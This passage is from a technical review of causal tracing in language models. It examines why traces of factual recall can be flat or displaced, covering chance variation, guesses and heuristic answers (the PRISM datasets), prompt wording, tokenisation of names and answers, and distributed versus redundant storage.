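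If the layers do work together, the higher peak from the window correctly measures their joint effect, and adding up the single-layer effects understates it. But a researcher who attributes the whole effect to the layer in the middle of the window exaggerates that layer's role. Zhang and Nanda recommend restoring single layers first and using windows only if the individual effects seem small.

### Chance variation and the search for a peak

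Each draw of noise damages the subject differently, so the measured effects vary between draws. Averaging over more draws makes the estimate more precise, but slowly, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of draws. Suppose, for illustration, that the effect of restoring a particular state has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between draws. The average of ten draws, the number Meng and colleagues used, would then have a standard error of about 3.2 points, so a real effect of 4 points would be hard to distinguish from zero.

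Searching the whole grid makes this harder. The Space Needle prompt has 336 states to test. If none of them had any effect and their errors were independent, the largest measured effect would usually be almost three standard errors above zero. With the figures above, that is about 9 points, similar to the average effect at the early site in the 2022 study. Neighbouring states have similar errors, so the largest effect expected by chance is smaller than this. But the highest cell in a single trace can still be due to chance, and a modest real effect elsewhere in the grid can be hard to distinguish from noise.

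Finding the peak on one set of data and measuring it on another avoids this bias. Lu and colleagues chose the best layer using 128 facts and then measured its effect on another 128. They restored outputs at the last token of the prompt, so their results concern the late site.

In Qwen3, the chosen layer, 44, was also the strongest in the second set. Restoring it raised the logit difference by 0.901 (95% interval 0.752 to 1.053). In Mixtral, the researchers chose layer 19, but restoring layer 21 had a slightly larger effect in the second set (0.496 against 0.457), so they describe layer 19 as part of a broader band. They drew noise only once per fact, which they list as a limitation. This matters less for an average over 128 facts, but the trace for any one fact would be much less certain.

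Effects also differ between prompts when they are measured exactly. Méloux and colleagues calculated the effect of every connection in GPT-2 small on individual prompts, without the approximations that researchers often use to save time. Across prompts for the same task, the standard deviation of a connection's effect was often about half its mean. Each effect was exact for its own pair of clean and corrupted inputs, so the variation arose because the model relied on the same connection to different degrees in different prompts. A trace from one prompt is therefore weak evidence about another.

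The differences grew when Méloux and colleagues used approximate scores to select whole circuits. They resampled the prompts 100 times and selected a circuit each time. On average, two circuits shared 56% of the connections that appeared in either one. They suggest 80% as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable. Selecting a circuit adds its own instability, because a small change in a score can move a connection across the cut-off. The 56% is therefore not an estimate of how much causal traces of facts would vary.

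Evidence on the effect of rewording is mixed. Méloux and colleagues found an average overlap of 80% between circuits when they paraphrased the prompts. Wu and colleagues selected a circuit for each sentence separately and found that the circuits differed between sentence templates. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost nothing in common. Averaging over both groups would make each group's effects look weaker.

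Unlike these tasks, a single fact has no large set of equivalent prompts to resample. Researchers can repeat the trace with new noise as often as they like, but this only shows how precise the trace is for one prompt. To find out whether a flat result holds for the fact or only for one sentence about it, they also have to reword the prompt, and a new wording may change how the model arrives at its answer.

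## Did the prompt make the model recall the fact at all?

A model can give the correct answer without recalling the fact. It may guess, rely on a surface cue such as the apparent origin of a name, or take the answer from other words in the prompt. In these cases a trace that shows no early site may be accurate, because the model never looked up the fact at the end of the subject's name.

Meng and colleagues suspected this in their piano trace, where no run of MLP layers at the name's tokens was decisive. They write that the model seems to rely mainly on "performing", a word outside the name, to guess that the person might play the piano. They call the trace typical of low-confidence predictions.

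A causal trace can't confirm this explanation directly, because the noise leaves "performing" intact. If restoring a hidden state at "performing" makes "piano" more likely, that state must contain information about the subject that attention moved there. To show that the word itself matters, a researcher would have to change it and see whether the answer changes.

Meng and colleagues kept only facts that the model answered correctly, so their 2022 sample could include correct guesses. Suppose a model always answers "piano" when it reads about a performer. It will be wrong about violinists, but the selection removes those cases and keeps the pianists, so the remaining answers look like knowledge.

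### The PRISM datasets

Saynova and colleagues built separate sets of prompts, called PRISM, to test whether guesses and surface cues produce different traces from recalled facts. These sets are unrelated to the editing method in *PRISM Edit*. Their opening example is "Astrid Lindgren was born in". A model that answers "Sweden" may have memorised Lindgren's birthplace, or it may only associate Swedish-sounding names with Sweden.

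They sort answers with three tests:

- **Fact completion.** The prompt must state an incomplete fact, and the answer must be of the right type, such as a place after "was born in". An answer such as "the" fails.
- **Confidence.** The answer must be among the model's top three predictions for at least five paraphrases of the prompt. An answer that appears for only one paraphrase counts as a guess.
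- **No heuristics.** The answer must not depend on a surface cue in place of a memorised fact.

The third test takes the most work because a model can often get the same answer from a cue in the prompt as from memory. Saynova and colleagues look for three kinds of cue. The answer may repeat part of the subject's name, as when a model completes "San Salcos, the capital of" with "Sal". The name may suggest the answer, which they check by having the model complete "[name] is a common name in the following country:". The rest of the prompt may suggest the answer, which they check by replacing the subject with "He", "She" or "It". They then use a popularity score, based on the subject's Wikipedia page views in 2019, to estimate whether the model has memorised the fact, because models memorise more facts about popular subjects. They treat a fact as unlikely to be memorised if the score is below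 1,000.

These tests give four groups, shown here for GPT-2 XL:

| Group | How Saynova and colleagues built it | Example and traced answer | Prompts (facts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic text | Wikipedia sentences cut off before an ordinary word | "Nara also enjoyed success in" → "the" | 1,000 |
| Guess | Obscure real subjects, with an answer that appears for one paraphrase only | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in" → "Russia" | 3,282 (3,181) |
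| Heuristic answer | Invented subjects, with a confident answer and one detected cue | "Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of" → "Ukraine" | 8,352 (1,868) |
| Exact recall | Popular real subjects, with a confident, correct answer and no detected cue | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" → "Singapore" | 1,322 (191) |

The factual prompts cover seven relations, including place of birth, citizenship and field of work. Saynova and colleagues built similar prompt sets for Meta's open Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

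### How the traces differed

Saynova and colleagues traced 1,000 prompts for each group and averaged the normalised indirect effects. In GPT-2 XL, only exact recall gave a clear peak in the middle MLP layers at the last subject token. For guesses and generic text, the late layers at the last token of the prompt had the largest effects. For heuristic answers, no position had a decisive effect, although the last subject token mattered more than it did for generic text. Results from the Llama models supported the same conclusions.

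Causal tracing normally finds no early site when a model guesses or answers from a cue. In a removal test, Saynova and colleagues blocked the last token's attention to the subject in clean runs, nine layers at a time. The answer's probability fell by about 80% for exact recall, 40% for guesses and 7% for generic text. The model therefore uses some information about the subject when it guesses, even though restoring the last subject token did not bring the answer back.

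For heuristic answers, blocking the subject made little difference overall. The answer became more likely when the cue was in the wording, but only slightly less likely when the cue was in a person's name, which is odd because the name is the source of the cue. Saynova and colleagues say this needs further analysis.

The groups differ in more than how the model reached its answer. The exact-recall subjects are better known, and the model's answers about them are all correct and generally have higher probabilities. The heuristic group's subjects don't exist, and many of the guesses about them are wrong. The experiment therefore shows how a model's guesses look in a trace, but it doesn't isolate the correct ones, which are the only guesses that would pass the 2022 selection.

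Probability alone may explain part of the contrast. When Saynova and colleagues traced the least probable answers in each group instead of the most probable, the last token of the prompt had larger effects. They suggest that their confidence test may miss some uncertain answers, or that models behave differently at high and low probabilities. Separating recall from confidence would require comparing recalled facts with guesses of similar probability.

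### A mixture that looks like recall

Saynova and colleagues then averaged the normalised effects for 330 exact-recall prompts, 340 heuristic answers and 330 guesses. The average had the familiar peak in the middle MLP layers at the last subject token, even though two-thirds of the prompts came from groups without a clear peak there. A strong effect in the other third was enough to produce the peak, which did not depend on the recalled facts having higher probabilities because the effects were normalised. In an unnormalised average like the one from 2022, the recalled facts count for even more and dominate the result.

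Saynova and colleagues' result means that the 2022 average could have come from such a mixture, but they don't claim to have proved that it did.

They looked for evidence of a mixture in the 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, which they treat as the basis of the 2022 conclusion (Meng and colleagues report averages over 1,000). Their filters marked 510 prompts as likely to rest on heuristics: 335 because of the wording, 155 because of the name and 20 because of both. Separately, they found 365 prompts about subjects so obscure that the model had probably not memorised the fact.

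These two groups share 172 prompts, so 703 of the 1,209 prompts (58%) failed at least one check. Another 478 passed both, and the remaining 28 apparently had no popularity score.

The true number of recalled facts could be higher or lower than 478. It could be higher because a cue means only that the model could have answered without recall. The name filter marked most of the 205 prompts about people to which it applied, but many people do come from the country their name suggests, and a model may well have memorised those facts too. However, some of the 478 may be guesses, since CounterFact supplies only one prompt per fact and Saynova and colleagues therefore couldn't apply their confidence test.

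The filters also miss cues. They found none in 1,771 of GPT-2 XL's confident answers about invented subjects, although the model can't have memorised facts about things that don't exist. More than half of these answers, 938, were about which country a city is the capital of. Saynova and colleagues suspect that the form of a city's name can suggest its country, and their name filter does not cover cities.

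The study compares traces for the new PRISM prompts, not for the marked and unmarked CounterFact prompts, so we can't tell how many of the flat traces in the 2022 sample came from guesses or heuristics.

### Telling the groups apart from a trace

If recalled facts and guesses have different traces, it might be possible to identify a guess from its trace alone. Saynova and colleagues trained a small neural network to sort traces into the four groups, using the effects at the first subject token, the last subject token and the last token of the prompt. It was right 72% of the time for GPT-2 XL, 74% for the larger Llama model and 78% for the smaller one, compared with 25% for random choice.

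The network labels prompts well above chance, but not accurately enough to diagnose a single fact. In the GPT-2 XL test, it labelled 180 of 250 exact-recall prompts correctly, but labelled 52 as heuristic answers and 15 as guesses. Of the 225 prompts it labelled as exact recall, 45 belonged to other groups. Generic text was the easiest group to identify, and a researcher would rarely mistake it for a fact anyway. The network labelled 67% of the prompts in the other three groups correctly.

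Even that figure may be too high for new facts. The exact-recall prompts for GPT-2 XL come from at most 191 facts, each in several wordings. Unless the researchers kept all the wordings of a fact in either the training set or the test set, many of the test facts also appeared in the network's training data. The network may also have learned to distinguish popular, obscure and invented subjects rather than recall, guessing and heuristics.

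### Prompts that give the answer away

In some prompts the subject hardly matters. Almost any reader would complete "[name] professionally plays the sport of ice" with "hockey", and the obvious word after "expertise is in the field of quantum" is "physics". Such prompts got into CounterFact's known facts because Meng and colleagues kept the model's own continuation as part of the prompt. The model could generate "ice" itself, and its prediction of "hockey" would then count as a known fact.

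The same procedure produced eight prompts containing "not", such as one stating that Louis Bonaparte's language is not the language of the "French". The dataset counts "French" as the correct answer, although the completed sentence denies the fact.

Saynova and colleagues measured the total effect for all 1,209 prompts, using noise at the 2022 level. In 22 cases, adding noise to the subject made the answer more likely, and 18 of these prompts had a cue in the wording. One recurring pattern was "is affiliated with the religion of", which always led to the answer "Islam". In another 37 cases, the noise removed less than 40% of the answer's original probability. Together, these 59 prompts make up about 5% of the set.

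A weaker version of the problem affects more prompts. Across the whole set, the relative fall in probability tended to be smaller when the wording suggested the answer, with a rank correlation of −0.41 (−1 would mean a perfect inverse ordering, and 0 no relationship).

A small total effect can also mean that the noise was too weak. Stronger noise should increase the effect in that case, but not if the intact words are enough to produce the answer. If they are, the trace can't show where the model stores the fact, because the model can complete the sentence without recalling the fact.

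### Different wordings of the same fact

The Eiffel Tower prompts in *KnowledgeDebugger* all led GPT-2 XL to answer "Paris", but their peaks fell at layers 16, 12 and 20. The prompts differ in how strongly they point to a city. "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" calls for a city, while "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" could continue with "Paris", "France" or "the world". Some of the variation in peak layer may come from this difference, as well as from how the model recalls the location.

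The Space Needle prompts show a cue in the wording more clearly. The causal tracing effect peaked at layer 18 for "The Space Needle is located in downtown" and at layer 14 for "You can find the Space Needle in downtown". The tool also converts the hidden state at each layer into a ranking of possible next tokens, as if the model had stopped there. "Seattle" was in the top ten by layer 3 for one wording and layer 2 for the other, well before either peak.

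*KnowledgeDebugger* attributes this to an association between "downtown" and "Seattle". With the prompt "In the downtown district you will spot the iconic Space Needle of", "Seattle" no longer appeared in the early layers, but the peak was still at layer 14. So, at least in this example, the cue seems to help the model reach the answer without determining where the trace peaks.

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, studied the effect of wording on a larger scale and at a finer level. They looked for the individual neurons, the single units inside MLP layers, that contribute most to an answer. They gave each model several wordings of each fact and measured how far the selected neurons overlapped:

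consistency score = neurons selected for more than one wording ÷ neurons selected for any wording

They called a fact inconsistent if its score fell below a threshold, and repeated the analysis with three methods of selecting neurons. The table gives the results for a fixed threshold:

| Model | Facts inconsistent under all three methods | Average score of the consistent facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 42% | 0.21 to 0.25 |
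| Llama 2 7B | 55% | 0.20 to 0.21 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77% | 0.16 to 0.19 |

The percentages depend on the threshold. When Chen and colleagues derived it from the distribution of scores instead, they found 53%, 70% and 70%. But even the consistent facts had low scores, so most of their selected neurons appeared for only one wording.

Chen and colleagues also tried to erase facts by setting the weights of the selected neurons to zero. In Llama 3 8B, erasing the neurons for one wording of an inconsistent fact had a success score of 0.34 on that wording but 0.04 on the others. For consistent facts, the scores were 0.28 and 0.30. Erasing the neurons for every wording of an inconsistent fact raised the score on other wordings to 0.40 but roughly doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text.

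They conclude that, for many facts, the relevant neurons are tied to the query rather than the fact. This differs from the idea that some prompts don't elicit recall, because two wordings may both elicit it by different routes, and only one route may produce a clear peak.

The study gives a good reason to trace several wordings, but the 77% doesn't estimate how many causal traces would change with rewording. A layer contains thousands of neurons, so the model could use different neurons for two wordings and both traces could still peak at the same layer and token. The study also doesn't show how often rewording would turn a flat trace into one with a clear peak.

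### Several valid answers, dates and ambiguous names

A standard trace follows the probability of a single answer. If the prompt allows several, the model may recall the right information but express it with a different answer. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model given "The Eiffel Tower is in" assigns 30% to "Paris" and 40% to "France" in the clean run, and noise cuts both to 2%. Restoring one state might raise "France" to 70% and "Paris" to only 3%. Restoring that state has recovered the tower's location, but the trace for "Paris" shows almost no effect.

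Some standard templates are ambiguous. For example, "[X] was founded in" can be completed with a place or a year. When Saynova and colleagues replaced the subjects of such prompts with generic words, GPT-2 XL mostly gave years, although the dataset's correct answers are places.

In a related case from the set of guesses, GPT-2 XL completed "Haydn Bendall is originally from" with "England", while the dataset's answer is "Essex". Essex is in England, so the model may have been right. When an answer appears for only one paraphrase, the model may therefore have been choosing among valid answers rather than guessing.

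In Llama 3 8B Instruct, *PRISM Edit* traced 500 facts whose correct answers change over time, using prompts that stated a date. When noise was added to the subject, the usual early site appeared in MLP layers 4 to 8, with a largest average indirect effect of 0.549. When noise was added to the date, restoring MLP outputs at the last subject token had almost no effect. The effects were spread over more positions, and attention at the last token of the prompt had an average effect of 0.356 at layer 10. The same prompts can therefore show a clear early site or none, depending on which words the researcher corrupts.

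The date also made little difference to what the model retrieved about the subject. In layers 4 to 8, the hidden states at the last subject token had a cosine similarity of at least 0.97 across dates, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. If a prompt leaves out the date, the model presumably retrieves the same information but then divides its probability between past and present answers. This would weaken the traced answer without removing the early lookup, although *PRISM Edit* doesn't test this directly.

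The current year is a more extreme case, because a model may have no settled answer to recall. Van Adrichem and colleagues asked OLMo2-7B for the year with ten different prompts. Before instruction tuning, the model's answers varied between prompts, averaging 2016, and had a mean probability of 5.7%. After instruction tuning, it answered 2023 every time, with a mean probability of 52.5%.

The verb-tense test gave much more consistent evidence. Van Adrichem and colleagues took prompts such as "In 1960 there" and replaced the hidden state's value along one direction, at the last token of the year, with the value for another year. This changed the verb's tense as expected across layers 4 to 22.

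Telling models in the prompt that it was a different year changed their direct answer in 94.6% of cases, but changed the year implied by their verb tenses in only 1.7%. So two prompts that seem to require the same information can depend on different parts of what a model has learned.

When a name is ambiguous, the model may recall a fact about someone else. The nearest evidence is from the invented names in PRISM. GPT-2 XL associated "Nina Schopenhauer" with philosophy and "Roch Chagnon" with anthropology, probably because of the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer and the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon. A trace for such a prompt might have a strong peak at the surname even though the model has no information about the person named. The trace for Madame de Montesson may reflect a similar shortcut, since the decisive word was "Madame" and a French title makes a French place of death more likely.

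### Answers already in the context

When a prompt contains the answer, the model can copy it instead of recalling it. This happens routinely in retrieval-augmented generation, where a system finds relevant documents and puts them before the question. Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues studied this in *From RAGs to rich parameters* (2024), using the CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL answers correctly. For each prompt, they had GPT-4 write a short context that mentioned the answer once.

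Across 50 prompts in Llama 2 7B, the average indirect effect of the MLP layers at the last subject token was 0.2 without the context and 0.0375 with it. The effect fell similarly in Phi-2, a smaller model from Microsoft.

The two figures are not directly comparable, because Wadhwa and colleagues corrupted only the subject when the prompt had no context, but both the subject and the context when it had one. With the context, a restored subject state had to offset much more corruption, which may explain part of the fivefold difference.

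Their removal test avoids this problem because it starts from a clean run. Blocking the last token's attention to the subject in the question lowered the answer's probability by less than 5% in both models. Blocking its attention to the answer in the context lowered it by 20% in Llama 2 and 25% in Phi-2. The models therefore relied more on the context than on the subject, although drops of only 20% to 25% suggest that the answer also reached the last token by other routes.

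Like a retrieved document, worked examples, earlier turns in a conversation or a phrase such as "the French landmark" can supply part of the answer. If the trace for a fact has a clear peak when the fact is prompted on its own but is flat in a longer prompt, the added text is a likely cause.

### Memorised phrases

A model can also complete a sentence from memory without recalling a fact about its subject. GPT-2 XL completes "From Wikipedia, the free" with "encyclopedia" and ".co." with "uk", because its training data contained these strings often. These answers are confident and memorised, which makes them a useful contrast to guesses.

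An informal comparison of about 40 prompts suggests that such phrases have clear traces, but at different depths. In each trace, restoring the corrupted token worked best in the lower layers and restoring the last token in the upper layers. The switch happened around layers 7 to 13 for strings such as ".co.uk", 15 to 22 for common English phrases and 25 to 35 for facts. This may be because a model needs fewer layers to recognise a familiar string than to recall a fact about a subject.

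This is weak evidence about the cause. The prompts were few and chosen by hand, the phrases were easier for the model than the facts, and the noise was stronger than in the 2022 study. But it suggests that a clear peak doesn't prove factual recall, because the model may only be finishing a phrase when the prompt is a well-known slogan or title.

### Memorised facts that still lack a peak

A missing peak needs a different explanation if the model has memorised the fact, answers confidently and gives the same answer under many wordings. The PRISM results don't rule out such cases, because the exact-recall group has a clear peak on average but individual facts in it may lack one. The network that classified the traces misclassified 67 of 250 exact-recall prompts as heuristic answers or guesses, which suggests that some recalled facts have traces unlike the group's average.

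Some of those 67 prompts may have been in the wrong group, since page views are only a rough guide to memorisation and the filters miss some cues. Even so, we can't assume that a flat trace means the model was guessing. If we did, every fact without a peak would count as one the model had not recalled, and the localised factual association hypothesis would be impossible to test. Evidence of recall has to come from somewhere other than the trace, such as the model's answers to paraphrases and to the same prompts with invented names.

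## Can tokenisation and multi-word names move or blur the signal?

A model can recall a fact about a subject only once it has identified the subject, and it receives the name in pieces called tokens. A tokeniser is the program that cuts text into tokens. Most tokenisers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from very short units and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs most often in a sample of text. Common words end up as single tokens, while rarer words and names stay split into several.

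The tokens that make up a name often mean nothing by themselves. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives examples from Llama 2, which splits "Eiffel Tower" into E, iff, el and Tower. The model splits "Hawaii" into two tokens when it is capitalised (Hawai, i) and four when it is not (ha, w, ai, i).

The letters "iff" in "Eiffel" also occur in "Cardiff" and "tariff", so a store of facts could not identify the Eiffel Tower from "iff" alone. The model first has to build a vector that represents the Eiffel Tower. The whole name is first available at "Tower", which is the usual explanation for why the early site is at the last subject token.

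The number of tokens in the subject also limits how much a restored run can recover. If the subject is a single token, restoring its input vector removes all the noise, so the restored run is identical to the clean run and the normalised indirect effect is 100% by construction. No single input vector can do this for a longer name. Restoring the input vector of "Tower" leaves "E", "iff" and "el" noisy, so the input still doesn't identify the tower. The clean state at "Tower" becomes useful only at layers where it contains information from the earlier tokens. So if the noise damaged the answer, a grid of hidden states that includes the input vectors can be flat only when the subject has several tokens.

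### Names that are settled before the last word

Feucht and colleagues note that a model may identify the Eiffel Tower after reading only "The", "E" and "iff", depending on how common the name is and what the context suggests. This would move the peak to an earlier token.

The displaced traces that Meng and colleagues published fit this idea. Two of their prompts are very similar sentences about Microsoft products, the NTFS file system and Windows Media Player. For NTFS, the MLP layers at the last letter were decisive, even though the name is a spelled-out acronym. For Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", and some of the information also seemed to pass through attention at "Media".

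The difference makes sense if the model looks up a fact as soon as it has read enough of the name. The first letter of NTFS is little help in identifying its developer, but "Windows" is enough to suggest Microsoft. The hidden state at "Windows" presumably supplies the link between Windows and Microsoft, which gives the right answer because both products have the same maker.

The same reasoning applies to "Mitsubishi Electric". Several other Mitsubishi companies also have their headquarters in Tokyo, so "Electric" adds little information about the location. The trace for Madame de Montesson looks similar, but the model may have guessed from her French title instead of recalling a fact about a related subject.

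Meng and colleagues measured which tokens were decisive, but the idea that the model settled on an answer before the name ended is an inference. Names whose first word suggests the wrong answer could test it. For example, "Apple" suggests Steve Jobs, but the Beatles founded Apple Records. If the inference is right and a model correctly completes "Apple Records was founded by", restoring the state at "Apple" alone shouldn't bring back the right answer, and the peak should fall at "Records" or later.

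### How averaging by position hides these peaks

Names differ in length, so researchers who average over many facts have to group tokens by role, such as the first or last subject token. The average makes it easy to miss facts whose effect peaks at a different token from the rest. Suppose 80 out of 100 facts have an effect of 20 points at the last subject token and none elsewhere, while the other 20 have the same effect at the first subject token instead. The averages are 16 points at the last token and 4 at the first. The 4 points come from a strong effect in a fifth of the facts, but they look like a weak effect in all of them.

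The 2022 figures give a rough idea of how much is lost by using the best fixed position and layer for every prompt. Choosing the best run of MLP layers for each prompt instead raised the correct answer's average probability by 8.6 points, compared with 2.9 points for attention layers. Picking the best result for each prompt inflates both gains, but the larger gain for MLP layers suggests that the location of their strongest effect varies more from fact to fact, unless their effects are just noisier. The figures don't show how much of this variation is between tokens and how much is between layers.

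Average effects at the earlier tokens can even be negative, as Meng and colleagues found in GPT-NeoX. In smaller models, they were only low. A negative average doesn't rule out a strong positive effect at the first word for a minority of names.

The last subject token also stands out less in models that read in both directions. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) reports that in mT5, a multilingual model from Google, the first subject token mattered only slightly less than the last. The part of mT5 that reads the prompt lets every token draw on the words after it, so the first token of a name can also represent the whole name.

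Sometimes the important span is wider than the name. *Does Time Have Its Place?* (2025) traced facts that depend on a year and found that restoring the subject and the year together gave the largest recovery, concluding that the model treats the subject in a given year as a single entity. This is hard to reconcile with *PRISM Edit*, which found that the date barely changed the state at the last subject token. Word order could explain some of the disagreement, because the state at the subject's tokens can include information about the year only if the year comes first.

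### How models assemble words and names

Other research has directly studied how a model combines the pieces, a process called detokenisation. Feucht and colleagues trained simple classifiers that take the hidden state at one position and predict the token there or at a nearby position. They applied these classifiers to 5,063 CounterFact prompts that Llama 2 7B answered correctly.

The classifiers could still identify the current and previous tokens after several layers at most positions, but their accuracy fell sharply in the early layers at the last token of a subject's name. The drop was much smaller at the name's first and middle tokens. Feucht and colleagues call this erasure and suggest that the model replaces information about the individual tokens with a representation of the whole name. Accuracy also fell at the last tokens of ordinary words that the tokeniser had split, so the model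 may process "northeastern" and "Eiffel Tower" in much the same way.

Erasure does not show what replaces the pieces as they become harder to read. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested whether the whole word does. They artificially split words that Llama 2 7B normally reads as one token, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". At layer 15, the hidden state of the last piece was closest to the vector of the original word in more than 80% of cases.

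Words that the tokeniser always splits have no single vector to compare with. For these, Kaplan and colleagues inserted the last piece's hidden state into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. With states from layers 5 to 7, the model reproduced the word in up to 64% of cases. For 22.6% of the words, no layer worked. The model may not have assembled those words, or it may have represented them in a form that the test couldn't detect.

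Kaplan and colleagues also checked whether assembly matters for recalling facts. They asked for the capitals of countries whose names are normally single tokens, and removed some MLP outputs at the last piece of the split name:

| Condition | Correct capitals |
|---|---|
| Name intact | 95% |
| Name split into two tokens | 88% |
| Name split, random MLP outputs removed | 74% |
| Name split, MLP outputs matching the country's name removed | 41% |

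The targeted removal affected only about 5% of layers. It's the most direct evidence that a model that can't assemble a name has trouble recalling facts about the thing it names. But the removed outputs may also have carried facts about the country, so the extra damage might not come from failed assembly alone.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced the process with activation patching. They also split single-token words into pieces and scored each split by how similar the last piece's state was, near the end of the network, to the intact word's state. They then paired successful splits with unsuccessful ones. For instance, "po" + "or" came close to "poor", but "err" + "or" did not come close to "error".

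These two splits share their last piece, so any difference must come from the first piece. Copying one attention output at "or" from the successful run into the other moved the result towards the successful word, and on average this closed 53% of the gap between the runs. The effect came from layer 1, the second layer of Llama 2 7B. In pairs that shared the first piece instead, copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the MLP output closed 53%. So attention brings in information about the earlier pieces, and the MLP layer combines it with the last one.

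Words split into more pieces needed more layers. The hidden state at the last piece was enough to close 80% of the gap by layer 2 for two-piece words and by layer 6 for six-piece words. Across twelve models, the number of layers depended on how the model represents word order. Models with rotary position encoding, which is common in recent models such as Llama, needed 1 to 5 layers, while those that learn a separate vector for each position, as GPT-2 does, needed 5 to 10.

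If names behave like these artificially split words, the early site should start a few layers later for longer names. That would blur an average over names of different lengths, but it wouldn't flatten the trace of a single fact. Busigin and Pinter didn't test real multi-token names because their method needs a single-token version for comparison, so this is an extrapolation.

A model can also fail to assemble a word from its tokens. When Busigin and Pinter split "advanced" into "advance" and "d", the model's next predictions included "raft" and "iet", as if "d" had begun a new word. A similar failure in a person's name could prevent recall and leave a flat trace. But most studies trace only facts that the model answers correctly, which should remove many of these cases. In most of those that remain, the model would have answered from a cue elsewhere in the prompt.

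Assembling a name from its tokens may even produce an effect that looks like storage. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), a follow-up to the original causal tracing study, reports that GPT-J's earliest attention layers have a strong effect at the last subject token, and attributes this to the model recognising the name as a unit. Freezing attention instead of the MLPs barely changed the effects of the hidden states, so GPT-J doesn't seem to retrieve the fact through attention at that token.

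### Does a longer name give a weaker trace?

No study appears to have measured how the strength of a trace changes with the number of subject tokens. The closest evidence comes from Choe and colleagues, who suspected that multi-token names might explain why early attention layers mattered so much in Qwen models. To test this, they built a set of 100 prompts with single-token subjects and repeated the restoration experiment on four models.

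GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 still had their main effects in early MLP layers, while Qwen 2.5 and a DeepSeek model based on it had stronger effects in early attention layers. So the number of tokens in the name doesn't explain the Qwen result.

The token right after the subject did have a larger effect in all four models. Choe and colleagues suggest that a longer name gives the model several positions over which to build up facts, whereas with a one-token name the model continues this work at the next word. Another possibility is that the model needs the next word to determine whether the name has ended. For example, "Paris" could be the city or the start of "Paris Hilton" until a word such as "is" follows it. There is no direct evidence for either explanation. In either case, a researcher who looks only at the last subject token will miss part of the effect.

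The experiment compares one-token names with the usual mixture, but doesn't compare names of two, three and four tokens with one another. One-token names also tend to be common words, and models usually know more about common subjects. A fairer comparison would trace the same fact with the name intact and artificially split. Kaplan and colleagues split names this way for capitals, and accuracy fell from 95% to 88%. This suggests that Llama 2 handles most two-way splits, but they didn't measure the effect on the trace.

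### Answers of several tokens

Tokenisation affects the answer as well as the subject. Meng and colleagues score the probability of one object token, and other work does much the same. For example, *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) studies questions with several correct answers and follows the first token of each answer through the network.

This works well for "Seattle", but "New" could begin New York, New Orleans or New Delhi. The probability of a two-token answer is

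P(New York) = P(New) × P(York, given New)

The figures below are invented, but they show how far the first token can mislead:

| Run | "New" | "York" after "New" | "New York" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| Corrupted | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Restored | 50% | 10% | 5% |

If we score only "New", restoring the state recovers 30 of the 40 points lost, a normalised indirect effect of 75%. But the model now favours another city that begins with "New", and the full answer is less likely than in the corrupted run, so the apparent peak is false.

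A shared first token can also hide a real effect. If the rest of the prompt makes an American city likely, "New" may stay fairly probable even when noise is added to the subject. The total effect is then small, so there is little probability to recover, even though the model may no longer be able to identify the correct city.

Scoring the whole answer avoids both problems. The researcher measures the probability of "New", adds "New" to the prompt, measures the probability of "York" with the same noise and restored state, and multiplies the two probabilities. Lu and colleagues instead kept only facts with single-token answers, which is simpler but excludes many people and places with longer names.

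### Errors in marking the subject and the answer

Some flat or displaced traces probably come from mistakes in preparing the prompt. Nobody seems to have published counts of these mistakes, but their effects can be predicted from how the method works.

| Error | Example | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The marked subject is too short | Noise on "Media Player" but not "Windows" | The answer survives, so the total effect is small |
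| The marked subject ends at the wrong token | "Need" recorded as the end of "Space Needle" | The peak appears one row away from where the researcher looks |
| The subject appears twice | Noise on the first mention only | The model reads the name from the second mention |
| The scored answer lacks its leading space | "Seattle" instead of " Seattle" | The probability is close to zero in all three runs |
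| The next word is an article | "The Amazon River flows into", scored on "Atlantic" | The model predicts "the", and the traced answer has little probability to lose |

Many tokenisers treat a word with a space before it as a different token from the same word without one. If the prompt ends with a space, the model has to continue with the form without the space, which is rare in that position. A name at the start of a prompt may also split differently from the same name in mid-sentence, which can shift the marked subject.

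Meng and colleagues' procedure avoids the article problem because any "the" that the model writes before the object becomes part of the prompt. A researcher who uses a bare template has to add the article by hand.

You can spot most mistakes on the answer side in the clean run, because the scored token should be among the model's top predictions. A wrongly marked subject won't show up there, since that run has no added noise. To catch that mistake, it helps to print the tokens and mark the noisy ones, as Hase and colleagues do with asterisks in their Space Needle plot.

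## Is the fact spread over many components or held in several copies?

A trace can be flat even when the model has recalled the fact and the researcher has used enough noise and marked the right tokens. One remaining explanation is that no single state contains enough of the fact to produce the answer. Two kinds of storage are discussed in this context, often together. In distributed storage, several parts of the model each supply a piece of the fact, and the model needs the pieces together to produce the answer. In redundant storage, several parts can each supply the whole fact.

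The two have opposite effects on a causal trace, and only distributed storage predicts a missing peak.

### What each kind of storage predicts

Suppose a model answers "Seattle" once it has one unit of evidence, and two sites in the network supply that evidence. If each site supplies half a unit, restoring one of them in the corrupted run gives the model only half a unit, so it still doesn't answer "Seattle". Damaging one of them in the clean run also leaves half a unit, so the model stops answering "Seattle".

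If each of the two sites supplies a full unit, restoring either one brings the answer back, but damaging only one doesn't change the answer because the other still supplies a full unit.

| Storage | Evidence per site | Restoring one site | Damaging one site |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site | 1 | Answer returns | Answer lost |
| Two sites, both needed | ½ | No answer | Answer lost |
| Two sites, either enough | 1 | Answer returns | Answer survives |
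| Three sites, any two enough | ½ | No answer | Answer survives |

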